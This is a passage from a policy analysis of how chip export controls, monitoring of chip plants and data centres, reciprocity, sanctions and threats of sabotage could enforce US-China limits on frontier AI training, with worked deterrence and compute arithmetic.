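Refusing to service existing machines could hurt sooner, since it might reduce the target's current output. The delay would depend on how many spare parts the factories had and how much repair work their own engineers could do. Wafers already in production would still become chips. A sender that doesn't know these things should not count on the cutoff taking effect by a particular date.

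### The shortage since 2022

The United States imposed its first broad controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022. More than two years later, DeepSeek's cheap and capable models made many people doubt that the controls were working. But by July 2026, the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was telling investors that computing power was his biggest constraint, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026) adds that training larger models would take far more compute than the company could get.

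Dinheiro Vivo's *DeepSeek diz que computação é maior desvantagem da China face aos EUA* reports from the same meeting that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips and had achieved results comparable to those of the leading American companies with about a twentieth of their compute. Liang put his company 12 to 18 months behind them. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, reports a gap of six to 18 months for the whole Chinese industry. As a founder talking to investors, Liang had an obvious reason to blame a lack of chips rather than a lack of talent, but his figures are at least plausible.

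We can check them against the growth of the largest training runs, which Epoch AI puts at about fivefold a year since 2020. If *s* is a developer's compute as a share of its rivals', then

months behind = 12 × ln(1/*s*) / ln 5.

A share of one-twentieth gives 22 months. DeepSeek's estimate of 12 to 18 months suggests that it made up some of the difference with better methods or by copying rivals' results.

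This history is better evidence about a leaky cutoff than a complete one. For much of the period, Chinese companies could still buy slower chips legally, and they smuggled or rented faster ones. A complete cutoff might have caused a shortage sooner, but companies would still have had the chips they had already bought.

### Violations that end before the penalty matters

Meta's Llama run lasted at least 54 days. If a developer starts a forbidden run of that length the day after a quarterly inspection, it finishes five weeks before the next one. If inspectors find the evidence on day 90, and a second check and a vote by the supplier governments take 30 days each, deliveries stop on day 150. Because new chips take three months to start work, the cutoff first affects the developer's supply of working chips around day 240, six months after it finished the model.

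A shortage might not stop the run even if the cutoff came first. At the speed assumed in MIRI's draft, 100,000 H100s would take about eight weeks to complete a training run as large as xAI's for Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Real clusters would take longer, but 100,000 H100s amount to less than 6% of the compute inside China. Beijing could take that much from companies that serve ordinary customers, so the cutoff would hurt those companies before it hurt the forbidden project.

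A finished cutoff does more damage to a project that needs its compute to keep growing, such as a series of ever larger models or a service for hundreds of millions of users, but even then the delay may be modest. Cutting off a supply of 400,000 chips a year left China, after three years, with 77% of the compute it would otherwise have had. By the formula above, that is a delay of about two months at the frontier. Cutting off 1.5 million chips a year left 48%, a delay of five to six months.

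Those conversions assume that other countries keep racing. Under an agreement that caps everyone's training, the frontier would stand still, so a violator with ageing chips would not fall behind. Its chips might become more useful. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a stock that lost 10% of its chips could do 2.7 times as much after a year. Limits on research might slow those improvements. Without such limits, the other countries could make the violator fall behind only by abandoning the cap.

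### Deterrence when the loss comes late

In the earlier example, the target gained 40 from a violation and lost 100 in a cutoff, so the probability of a cutoff had to exceed 40% to deter it. That assumed an immediate loss. Suppose instead that the target values a loss one quarter away at 90% of the same loss today. If the whole loss comes after a year, it counts as 66, and the probability has to exceed 61%. If it comes after two years, it counts as 43, and the probability has to exceed 93%.

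If the deal includes some remote access, part of the cutoff takes effect immediately. Suppose 30 of the 100 comes from closing cloud accounts on the first day and the other 70 arrives two years later. The loss then counts as 60, and the required probability falls from 93% to 67%. This is a further reason for the sender to rent out at least part of the compute.

Leaders with little time left in office might care even less about a loss two years away. But a government planning for a long competition in AI might weigh future losses more heavily than in these figures, and a slow cutoff would then deter it more.

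### Starting the clock earlier

The sender can make up for a slow penalty by acting when it sees preparations for a violation instead of waiting for the violation itself. A sudden increase in orders may mean that the target is stocking up because it plans to cheat, or because it fears an unfair cutoff. In either case, the sender can reasonably delay the next lot until the target explains its orders, whereas ending supply would punish an honest target for being afraid.

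Building a data centre also gives some warning. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned site with a gigawatt of power will take 12. Finke therefore recommends letting members leave an agreement on four months' notice, so that they could stay ahead of a non-member that had just started building. But a country that can use its existing data centres gives no such warning, so inspectors would also need to watch for chips moving from customer services to training.

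The time available for a response may shrink as an agreement gets older. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause frontier development while their compute keeps growing. A follower that begins six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated with a secret project at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheated after one year, and 5.7 months if it cheated after two. The time falls because the follower would have more compute for the project.

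In Gan's example, the agreement remains worthwhile only while catching up takes at least 6.9 months plus the time needed to respond. With less time than that, the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating outweighs what the countries gain from cooperating. The agreement lasts until month 19 if the response is immediate, but only until month 11 if it takes two months. By the same arithmetic, a response time of more than about five months would make the agreement unworkable from the first day.

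In Gan's model, the other country responds to a violation by restarting its own AI development, which it can do faster than it can deprive a rival of chips. The model's payoffs and monitoring costs are invented, so the exact dates mean little. But the window shrinks because growth in compute lets a violator catch up sooner, and this should worry a sender, since supplying chips during a pause adds to that growth.

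### How much stock an agreement should permit

A limit on unmonitored chips should be low enough that they cannot finish a forbidden run before someone can stop it. Let *X* be the cap on training in operations, *v* the number of operations an accelerator performs each second, and *t* the longest time in seconds between the start of a run and an effective response. The number of unmonitored accelerators should then stay below

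*N* = *X* / (*vt*).

With a cap of 10²⁷ operations, a six-month response and the speed that MIRI's drafters assume (about 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip), the limit on unmonitored compute is about 63,000 H100s. China has nearly 30 times that much compute, and a cutoff of new supply would come too late to matter, so inspectors would have to monitor almost all of it. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the limit would have to fall to 21,000 H100s after one year and 7,000 after two to prevent models of the same capability.

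Finding hidden chips would get harder as the limit fell. Koopmanschap and Barten think that satellites can reliably spot data centres above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. They also point out that an operator can cut power to every chip in a monitored facility from a single place. That would stop a run the same day, but only if the operator obeyed, and a government that had decided to cheat could order the operator to keep the power on.

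The number of monitored chips needs a ceiling for a different reason. The target could keep using them after expelling the inspectors. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that agreements are more stable when a defector cannot build a large lead. Delivering three million H200s at once would violate that principle, because it would more than double China's compute, and a later cutoff could not take the chips back.

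*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests quotas on how many chips a buyer may purchase. A yearly quota would slow the build-up but could still allow a large stock. At 400,000 chips a year, with 10% of the stock retired annually, the imported stock would eventually approach 4 million. An agreement could instead limit total compute and let the target buy a new chip only when it handed over or destroyed an old one of equal speed. The target would still get more efficient and reliable chips, and would still have future deliveries to lose. Its ability to cheat without those deliveries would stop growing, unless its own factories added more chips.

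## How substitutes reduce the leverage over time

Chip supply gives leverage only as long as the target has no substitute. China is developing three: its own accelerators, foreign suppliers that Washington does not control, and methods that need less compute. The faster these improve, the less time Washington has to hold out for a better bargain.

### Chinese processors

SMIC makes its best processors at roughly the 7-nanometre generation, which TSMC reached in 2018. TSMC is now at 2 nanometres, which packs transistors more densely. SMIC can still increase its output by processing more wafers and producing fewer faulty chips.

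Goldman Sachs expects China's supply of wafers at 7 nanometres and below to grow by 46% a year through 2035, according to Caixin's *China’s Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says* (2026). At that rate, supply would double about every 22 months. SemiAnalysis more cautiously estimates that SMIC alone will go from 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 to 80,000 in 2027. China's top chipmakers themselves plan a much larger increase, from under 20,000 wafers to 100,000 within one to two years, with another 500,000 added by 2030, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026).

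The Nikkei figures are targets rather than forecasts. Their starting point is less than half of what SemiAnalysis estimates SMIC alone could already make, so the two sources either define advanced chips differently or disagree about current capacity.

It also takes time for higher wafer output to increase the supply of accelerators. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a wafer into finished Ascend processors, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC.

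### Chinese memory

CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) identifies memory and lithography machines as the hardest bottlenecks. Memory will probably limit output first. Epoch AI relies on a forecast that CXMT will increase its production of high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Even so, Huawei could make only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it relied entirely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, not much more than the 880,000 expected for 2026, when it still has a foreign stockpile and is putting slower memory into half its chips.

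Growth could be much faster after that. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Chinese firms make 18 times as many wafers of this memory as at the end of 2026, and Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents.

These figures assume that CXMT gets better at making the memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, 20% to 30% of the units it makes of its most advanced version work, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. At a yield of 25%, CXMT would get about a third as much usable memory from each wafer as SK Hynix, other things being equal. CXMT has sent samples to Chinese chip designers and plans limited production by the end of 2026.

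Some analysts are far more optimistic. Bernstein projects that China's capacity to make AI chips will exceed domestic demand by 2028, Forkast reports. In August 2026 the market researcher TrendForce raised its forecast of Chinese chipmakers' share of China's AI chip sales that year from about 50% to nearly 90%, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. But IDC, another research firm, found that Nvidia still had 34% of the market in the first half of the year, according to Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*. TrendForce's forecast covers only high-end chips, which may explain part of the difference.

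Chinese chipmakers' share of the domestic market does not show whether China has enough chips, because that share would be 100% if China imported none, however few it made. Bernstein's projection addresses the shortage, but it is hard to reconcile with the memory figures unless Chinese buyers accept many chips with slower memory.

### Chinese lithography machines

SMIC prints its 7-nanometre chips with immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use an older technology than EUV and focus light through water. It exposes some layers of each chip several times to get finer patterns than the machine can print in one pass. Until China can make such machines itself, it can equip new advanced factories only with machines that the Dutch government allows it to import.

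AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* bases its estimate on how long ASML took to go from comparable machines to large-scale chip production at TSMC. It also quotes a March 2026 prediction by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis. The bank UBS based its forecast, reported in TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), partly on a surge in Chinese patents.

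| Forecast | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| UBS | Machines in high volume by 2028–2031 | Unlikely before 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | 7-nanometre chips on a large scale by 2032–2038 | 5-nanometre chips on a large scale by 2037–2044 |

The forecasts differ less than they seem to, because the first two are about machines and the last is about the chips made with them. ASML's EUV machines could be called pre-commercial from 2006 until 2019, so Patel and AI Futures Project could both be right about EUV.

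China began producing its own immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) chipmaking machines in July 2026. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* reports plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, though the machines still need testing and are far from matching ASML's. Those roughly 25 machines would equal only about a seventh of the approximately 180 DUV machines China imported between 2021 and 2024.

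China also has a prototype EUV machine that produces light but has not yet made a working chip. Beijing wants chips from it by 2028, but people familiar with the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to Tom's Hardware.

China could develop EUV machines faster than ASML did because it knows which methods worked, employs former ASML engineers and can take apart the machines it already owns. But an EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML's suppliers had decades of experience. Chinese chipmakers have also preferred foreign machines whenever they could get them, which has deprived domestic toolmakers of the practice they need.

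### Other foreign suppliers

A target can also replace a controlled product with one from a country that has not joined the controls. This hardly works for the best accelerators, because the foundries that could make them use American technology. It works better for some chipmaking equipment.

Huawei wants to make up for its less dense transistors by stacking two processor layers. It is starting with a phone chip in 2026 and plans the first stacked Ascend for 2030. Microscopic copper contacts have to join the layers, and Epoch AI finds that export controls do not cover most of the machines for that step. Besi, a Dutch company that leads in one type of these machines, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter.

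China's main obstacle is that most of the remaining suppliers are in allied countries that Washington can press to join the controls. The proposed MATCH Act would ban selling immersion DUV machines to five leading Chinese chipmakers and servicing the ones they already have. MacCarthy reports that it was part of the Senate's defence bill in November 2026.

American export controls on satellites show how allies can become substitute suppliers. American companies gave China technical help after failed rocket launches, and in 1999 the United States began to regulate exports of commercial satellites and their parts as munitions. Foreign customers, including in allied countries, then faced slower and stricter licensing. A French company designed satellites without the controlled American parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them.

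By one widely quoted industry estimate, the American share of the commercial satellite market fell from an average of 83% before 1999 to about 50% by the mid-2000s. Over six years, that means losing about 8% of the remaining share each year. A slump in satellite orders and growing European competition probably contributed too. Washington loosened its satellite export rules for most countries in 2014 but kept the ban on exports to China.

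The satellite precedent matters less for accelerators than for equipment. Europe already had satellite makers when the rules changed, but no company outside the reach of American controls makes chips close to Nvidia's best.

### Methods that need less compute

In April 2026 Chatham House argued that chip export controls rest on an outdated belief that better hardware decides who advances fastest. Developers can also make progress by improving their algorithms, changing model designs and making finished models cheaper to run. DeepSeek built a highly competitive model without the most advanced chips by managing memory better and training on data generated by other models. Chatham House says countries also benefit from spreading AI through their economies, and smaller models are often good enough for that.

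The usual reply to the argument that efficient methods can substitute for chips is that a country with more chips can use the same methods. If a leader has 20 times as much compute as its rival and both become three times as efficient, the leader can still do 20 times as much. The founder of DeepSeek, the standard example of an efficient AI developer, calls computing power his biggest constraint.

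The reply holds for a race, but it does not help a sender that wants to deny the target a particular capability. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a developer with a twentieth of the leader's compute could match today's best model in 2.7 years without buying new chips.

Epoch AI notes that new techniques could make AI less dependent on fast memory, which would ease the constraints on both Huawei and Nvidia. Huawei, the weaker side, would probably gain proportionally more because its memory shortage is more severe.

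### Whether using the leverage destroys it

A country that has lost its foreign chip supply has a stronger reason to develop a replacement. The Trump administration argues that selling American chips to China can remove that reason. Rhodium Group contrasts this "sliding scale" approach with the Biden administration's "freeze-in-place" controls. The Biden controls set a fixed limit on how good a chip China could buy, so that the American lead would grow as Nvidia's chips improved. Under a sliding scale, the limit rises as Chinese chips improve, so that Nvidia always has something slightly better to sell than Huawei does.

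The sliding scale is meant to work by drawing customers away from Huawei. When Chinese developers have to use Huawei's Ascend chips, they find faults in the software, Huawei fixes them, and the next developer has an easier time. Selling them Nvidia chips would interrupt that process. Controls on chipmaking equipment would stay in place under this strategy, because Nvidia would not want Huawei to have better factories.

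In this example, which uses invented figures, China makes 1 million H100-equivalents in the first year and increases its output by 40% a year without American sales. If Nvidia sells it 400,000 a year, Chinese growth either slows to 30% or stays at 40%.

| Year | No sales | Sales slow Chinese growth | Sales do not affect growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
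| 4 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Total | 10.9 | 11.0 | 12.9 |

Even if chip sales slow the growth of China's own industry as intended, China gets slightly more compute over the five years than it would have without them. The sender benefits later, because China produces 2.9 million H100-equivalents in the fifth year instead of 3.8 million. If Beijing builds up its industry at the same speed either way, the sales only give China another 2 million H100-equivalents.

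Rhodium Group thinks the US could arguably have kept China dependent on American chips before the October 2022 controls, but that Beijing will no longer accept such dependence. MacCarthy blames the controls for speeding up Chinese self-sufficiency, but also writes that Beijing prefers a temporary gap in capability to permanent dependence. This preference suggests that China would keep replacing American chips even if Washington loosened the controls.

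The events of 2026 support Rhodium Group's view on finished chips. TrendForce made its lower forecast in December 2025, the month Trump announced the H200 sales, and nearly doubled it eight months later, citing the Chinese government's active support for domestic chips. Substitution sped up even though Washington had loosened its rules. But few H200s arrived, so the year does not show what would have happened if Beijing had let them in. Analysts in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, from the Chinese state-run Global Times, make the broader claim that the trend is irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules, though Beijing has an obvious interest in making Washington believe that.

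For chipmaking equipment, there is better evidence that controls accelerated substitution. The Chinese memory maker YMTC bought roughly half of its equipment from American suppliers before Washington restricted it in 2022, and TrendForce relays a report that YMTC is now moving towards factories equipped mostly with Chinese tools. Chinese makers of etching and cleaning machines have also had unusually high sales since the controls. Before that, their customers had little reason to risk an inferior machine because they could buy the best. Selling the machines to China again could keep it dependent on ASML, but would also make it less dependent on Nvidia by helping it produce its own chips.

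### Japan's rare earths

Japan's experience after 2010 suggests that a buyer can keep reducing its dependence on a supplier even after shipments resume. In September 2010, during a dispute over Japan's arrest of a fishing captain, China held back rare-earth shipments to Japan for about two months. Japan was getting about 90% of its rare earths from China at the time. It put $250 million into the Australian producer Lynas, paid companies to recycle, and helped manufacturers find ways to use less. A decade later, China's share was about 60%.

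Rare earth prices soared after the dispute, then collapsed as Chinese supply recovered and demand fell. Molycorp, the main American producer, went bankrupt in 2015. Cheap supply can destroy a substitute producer, and supporters of chip sales hope it will do the same to Chinese chipmakers. But Lynas, an Australian rare earth producer, survived, partly because its Japanese lenders eased the terms of its debt. Beijing has more money to protect Huawei than those lenders had to protect Lynas, and it can also keep Nvidia's chips out of China.

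Japan's substitution was also incomplete. Japan still relied on China for nearly all of its heavy rare earths, which are needed for some of the strongest magnets. China could similarly replace most of the foreign chips it buys and still lack the best processors for training AI.

### How long a sender can wait

A sender might wait because it expects better terms later. Its inspectors might learn to check limits more reliably, or the target might fall further behind. Meanwhile, substitutes reduce its leverage. Let *d* be the share of leverage it loses each year, and *c* the share of its remaining leverage that it can turn into verified limits. Waiting another year pays only if *c* rises, in proportion, by more than

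*d* / (1 − *d*).

If leverage falls by 15% a year, *c* has to grow by about 18% a year to offset the loss. Suppose the sender starts with 100 units of leverage, and *c* is 40% today and rises by 10 percentage points a year (invented figures). The table shows the value of the limits the sender could obtain.

| Years waited | Leverage falls 10% a year | 15% a year | 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
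| 1 | 45 | 43 | 35 |
| 2 | 49 | 43 | 29 |
| 3 | 51 | 43 | 24 |
| 4 | 52 | 42 | 19 |

At a loss of 15% a year, the best time to bargain is after two years, but waiting gains the sender only about 3 units. If the sender waits four years expecting a loss of 10% a year, but the true rate is 30%, it loses more than half of what it could have had by bargaining at the start. A sender that is unsure of the rate should therefore be reluctant to wait long. The table also leaves out the danger from AI itself while there is no agreement.

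Leverage fell by only 8% a year in the satellite case and 4% a year in the rare-earth case. Losses that slow would be a reason to wait, but chip leverage may not decline steadily. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, China provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. Suppose China wants chips equal to a fifth of Nvidia's output each year and would import whatever Huawei could not make. Under Epoch AI's forecasts, the shortfall would grow from about 3.7 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 19 million in 2028. If Nvidia's output then stopped growing and Huawei reached Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, the shortfall would drop to between 2 and 8 million in 2030. It would fall more slowly if Nvidia's output kept growing, which is likely.

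On these figures, Washington's leverage grows for two more years and may then collapse, disappearing by 2028 if Bernstein is right. Deciding when to bargain therefore depends partly on a forecast of how much memory Chinese factories will produce.

### Why shifting leverage makes agreement difficult

A target that expects to need fewer foreign chips in a few years has reason to delay an agreement. If the sender's leverage falls by 15% a year, about 61% of it remains after three years, and the sender can then demand much less for the same supply. A target that cannot wait that long may offer a short agreement, take the chips while it needs them most, and negotiate again from a stronger position.

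The sender wants a long agreement but has reason to doubt that the target would keep it. In the earlier example, the target would gain 40 by breaking the limit and lose 100 in a cutoff. If a cutoff is certain to follow a violation and the loss shrinks by 15% a year, the target has reason to comply for only about five and a half years. If the loss shrinks by 30% a year, that period falls to about two and a half years. A sender offered a ten-year limit would therefore value only the first few years and offer fewer chips in return.

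Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both governments might prefer the ten-year agreement to none, but the target expects to grow stronger and cannot guarantee that it will still comply when it does. A sender that sees its leverage slipping may also tighten controls while they still hurt, which gives the target another reason to speed up its work on substitutes.

The two sides can reduce the problem by setting the limit to last as long as supply will still matter. The sender can also ask for the steps hardest to undo, such as a full declaration of data centres, before its leverage declines.

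This leverage depends on what each government believes about Chinese production, which Beijing has reason to exaggerate. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean EUV specialist, thinks China may be publicising prototypes partly to persuade Washington that US restrictions are pointless. Such announcements could also backfire by giving Washington more reason to doubt that China would keep a long agreement.

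AI Futures Project recommends ignoring announcements and watching whether Chinese factories use the new machines to make real wafers. Washington and Beijing would find it easier to reach a bargain if they agreed on that evidence. If Beijing expects to have enough chips by 2028 while Washington expects China's shortage to get worse until then, each will think waiting favours its own side.

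## Enforcing limits once the rival makes its own chips

Some analysts expect China to make enough accelerators for itself by 2028, and others expect it to take much longer. Once China can supply itself, the threat of a chip cutoff will no longer deter it, but an agreement on AI limits might need to last for decades. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties even though each built its own missiles and could not cut off the other's supply, so rivals can reach such agreements without this kind of leverage.

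### The two jobs that chip supply does

Control over chip supply lets the sender punish a violation. It also limits how many accelerators the target can own without the sender's knowledge, because foreign suppliers know roughly how many they have sold. A country that makes its own chips escapes both constraints, and the sender has to replace each one separately. It can use tariffs to punish a violation and cameras in factories to count chips, but neither measure does both.

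Keeping the count accurate becomes harder as Chinese output grows. In the earlier example, with a cap of 10²⁷ operations and a six-month response, unmonitored chips had to stay below about 63,000 H100s. Huawei should make about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, so uncounted chips would reach that limit if they made up 7% of the year's output. If Huawei made 12 million in 2030, the low end of Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, about 0.5% would reach it. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, the limit would have fallen below 800 H100s by then.

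### Monitoring chip plants and data centres

The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would have inspectors follow every AI chip from the factories that make its memory and processor, through testing and packaging, to a declared data centre. A member that suspected an undeclared site could request a short-notice "challenge inspection". If a majority of the treaty's council agreed, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

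Chip factories are a good place to start monitoring because they are large and few. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because several small data centres may one day be able to share a training run. A self-sufficient China would add a second supply chain to the one that runs through Taiwan, but inspectors would still need to watch only a limited number of processor, memory and packaging plants.

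Monitoring devices inside the chips would be harder to agree on, because Beijing might distrust a device built by Nvidia and Washington would distrust one built by Huawei. One solution is to seal each accelerator in an enclosure with a separate processor that checks its work. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready in less than two years and fitted to existing chips. If the two countries designed the device together, it would matter less who had made the accelerator. Ansari argues that such devices don't have to withstand every attack as long as tampering leaves evidence, a principle that nuclear inspectors also rely on.

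All of this requires the rival's continuing consent. A government can expel inspectors, as North Korea did, and the other side then knows something is wrong but has no penalty to impose. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for finding secret violations would not prevent open ones.

### Which part of monitoring fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute limit into three tasks. Inspectors have to keep monitored data centres from breaking the rules, bring all new chips under monitoring, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding undeclared chips is the first of these tasks to become impossible as the compute needed for a violation falls.

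The other two tasks get more expensive but remain possible for longer. Inspectors can check each chip in a monitored building, however few chips a violation needs. Chip factories are also larger and easier to find than the small data centres they could supply. But a small data centre is hard to tell from an ordinary building, employs fewer people and leaves fewer records.

Satellites may miss data centres with fewer than about 10,000 H100s, although that figure rests on a single study of public information and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide a data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

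A cluster of 10,000 H100s is too slow to break a high cap today. At the speed MIRI's drafters assume, it would need more than three years to perform 10²⁷ operations. But with algorithms improving threefold a year, it could produce an equally capable model in 13 months using the methods available one year from now, in four months using those available in two years, and in six weeks using those available in three.

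Restricting research would slow this decline, but China might find the restrictions especially hard to accept. The treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would restrict research into algorithms, better chips, and better ways of making them. If China had just built its own chip industry, it would have to stop improving it while its factories were still behind TSMC's.

Koopmanschap and Barten also assume that chip production will remain concentrated in a few firms, as they expect it to for the next few years. They don't consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what would follow a violation.

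### Reciprocity

In a reciprocal agreement, each side keeps its limits only while the other does. The main nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow worked this way. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of missiles, and the START treaty of 1991 limited each country to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. Scher and colleagues note that these treaties made each country responsible for letting the other check its compliance. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in START's first few years. The main risk for a country that cheated was that the other would start building again.

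A simple model with invented figures shows when this risk is enough. A country gains 20 for each quarter it cheats undetected. Once the other side finds out, both abandon their limits, and the renewed race leaves the cheater 10 worse off every quarter from then on. The country values each quarter at 90% of the one before.

| Quarters before detection | Gain from cheating | Loss from the renewed race | Better choice |
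|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 90 | Comply |
| 2 | 38 | 81 | Comply |
| 3 | 54 | 73 | Comply |
| 4 | 69 | 66 | Cheat |

Reciprocity holds here only if the other side discovers cheating within nine months. If the cheater lost only 5 a quarter from the race, the other side would have to discover the cheating within six months. Even immediate detection would not deter a government that expected to win the race, because it would not mind the race resuming. Reciprocity therefore depends on both governments believing that a race would leave them worse off.

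Ending a treaty is also a crude penalty. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty. It withdrew in 2019, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the treaty's limits. Ending an AI agreement over a violation would restart the dangerous training that the agreement was meant to stop.

Governments have sometimes used milder responses. In 1983 the United States discovered a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where a 1972 treaty forbade it. Washington kept the treaty but said it would not conclude a new one on long-range weapons until the radar came down, and Moscow agreed in 1989 to dismantle it. When Russia suspended its part in the New START treaty in 2023, the United States withheld its own data and refused inspections but kept to the limit on warheads. An AI agreement could similarly let one side exceed the cap by as much as the other had,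 or postpone a planned increase in the cap until the violator readmitted inspectors.

Proportionate responses may be harder with AI than with missiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise, so the two sides could easily disagree about the size of a violation. A small violation might also matter more with AI. A few extra missiles changed little when each superpower had thousands of warheads, but MIRI warns that a country might rush to build superintelligence if it thought it could finish before anyone stopped it. Countries that doubted they could stop it might then join the race.

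### Leverage over machines and memory

A country that makes all its own accelerators may still need foreign machines to produce them. AI Futures Project does not expect China to make 7-nanometre chips at scale with its own lithography machines until sometime between 2032 and 2038. The United States and its allies could therefore keep some leverage for several years after withholding finished chips stopped being an effective threat. They could refuse to sell spare parts or to service the machines that Chinese factories already use.

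Let *m* be the share of chip output that depends on foreign machines, and *f* the share of those machines that stop working each year without foreign parts. After *t* years without servicing, output as a share of its original level is

1 − *m* + *m*(1 − *f*)^*t*.

If *m* is 80% and *f* is 30% (invented figures), output falls to 76% after one year and 47% after three. If Chinese machines have already reduced *m* to 40%, output after three years is still 74%. The factories would keep adding chips to the country's stock while output fell, so this penalty works even more slowly than a cutoff of finished chips.

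The sender must also have something left to withhold. If the proposed MATCH Act ended servicing at the leading Chinese chipmakers, Washington could only offer to resume it, just as it can now only offer to lift the ban on high-bandwidth memory. That offer will lose value as China makes better memory of its own.

### Trade and financial sanctions

Wider economic sanctions would still hurt a country that made its own chips. The United States could raise tariffs, freeze assets or exclude Chinese banks from dollar payments, and some of these measures would take effect within days.

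These sanctions would also do much more damage to the United States than a chip cutoff, so Beijing would have more reason to doubt the threat. In the earlier example, the target gained 40 from a violation and lost 100 in a cutoff. Suppose its own chip production has reduced that loss to 20 and the chance of a cutoff is 70%. The expected loss is then only 14. If there is a 30% chance that Washington would also impose trade sanctions, they would have to inflict a loss of at least 87 to deter the target, almost as much as the original cutoff.

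Evidence from other nuclear powers is discouraging. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, but Russia kept fighting in Ukraine. North Korea kept its nuclear weapons despite sanctions that MIRI describes as crippling. China has a far larger economy than either, and in 2025 it showed that it could retaliate by withholding rare earths.

Economic pressure would work better on countries other than the United States and China. MIRI notes that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with one or both of them. If the two governments acted together, they could probably make other countries observe a limit, but this would not help either government punish the other.

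### Shared models and safety research

A continuing benefit, such as regular chip deliveries, can also give a country a reason to comply. The closest substitute for those deliveries would be remote access to a better AI model, because the provider could end it at once. This access might have some value even under a cap on training, since developers would still have models from before the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had exceeded their proposed cap by mid-2025.

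But Chinese models are only months behind American ones by most estimates, so access to American models might be worth little to Beijing. Chinese companies would also have to send their data to a foreign provider, and the provider would worry that they were using its outputs to train their own models.

Withholding safety research would be a poor sanction. A country that broke the limit would be training more powerful models, and denying it knowledge of how to control them would increase the danger to everyone. The two governments have good reason to share this research because it improves safety, rather than as a reward that either would withdraw.

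### Sabotage and force

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that neither superpower would let the other gain a decisive advantage through AI. Each would disable any rival project that threatened to produce such an advantage, and because both would know this, neither would start one. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Responses could range from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on data centres.

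They think that treaties will fail without the threat of force, and that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections. A government that doesn't want a rival to attack its ordinary data centres has a reason to show what they are used for. If this is right, the threat could replace chip supply as both a punishment and a way to obtain monitoring.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that such a regime is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's AI development and can sabotage it. This brings back the detection problem, because a state cannot sabotage a project it hasn't found. The United States would also have a lot to lose from an exchange of attacks on data centres, since American companies own most of the world's AI compute.

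The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies is meant to make force lawful and limited. If there is credible evidence of a forbidden project, a member may take "protective actions", which include cyber operations, chip seizures and military strikes. Except in an emergency, the member must try sanctions and other measures first. It must also state publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop. The other members promise not to retaliate.

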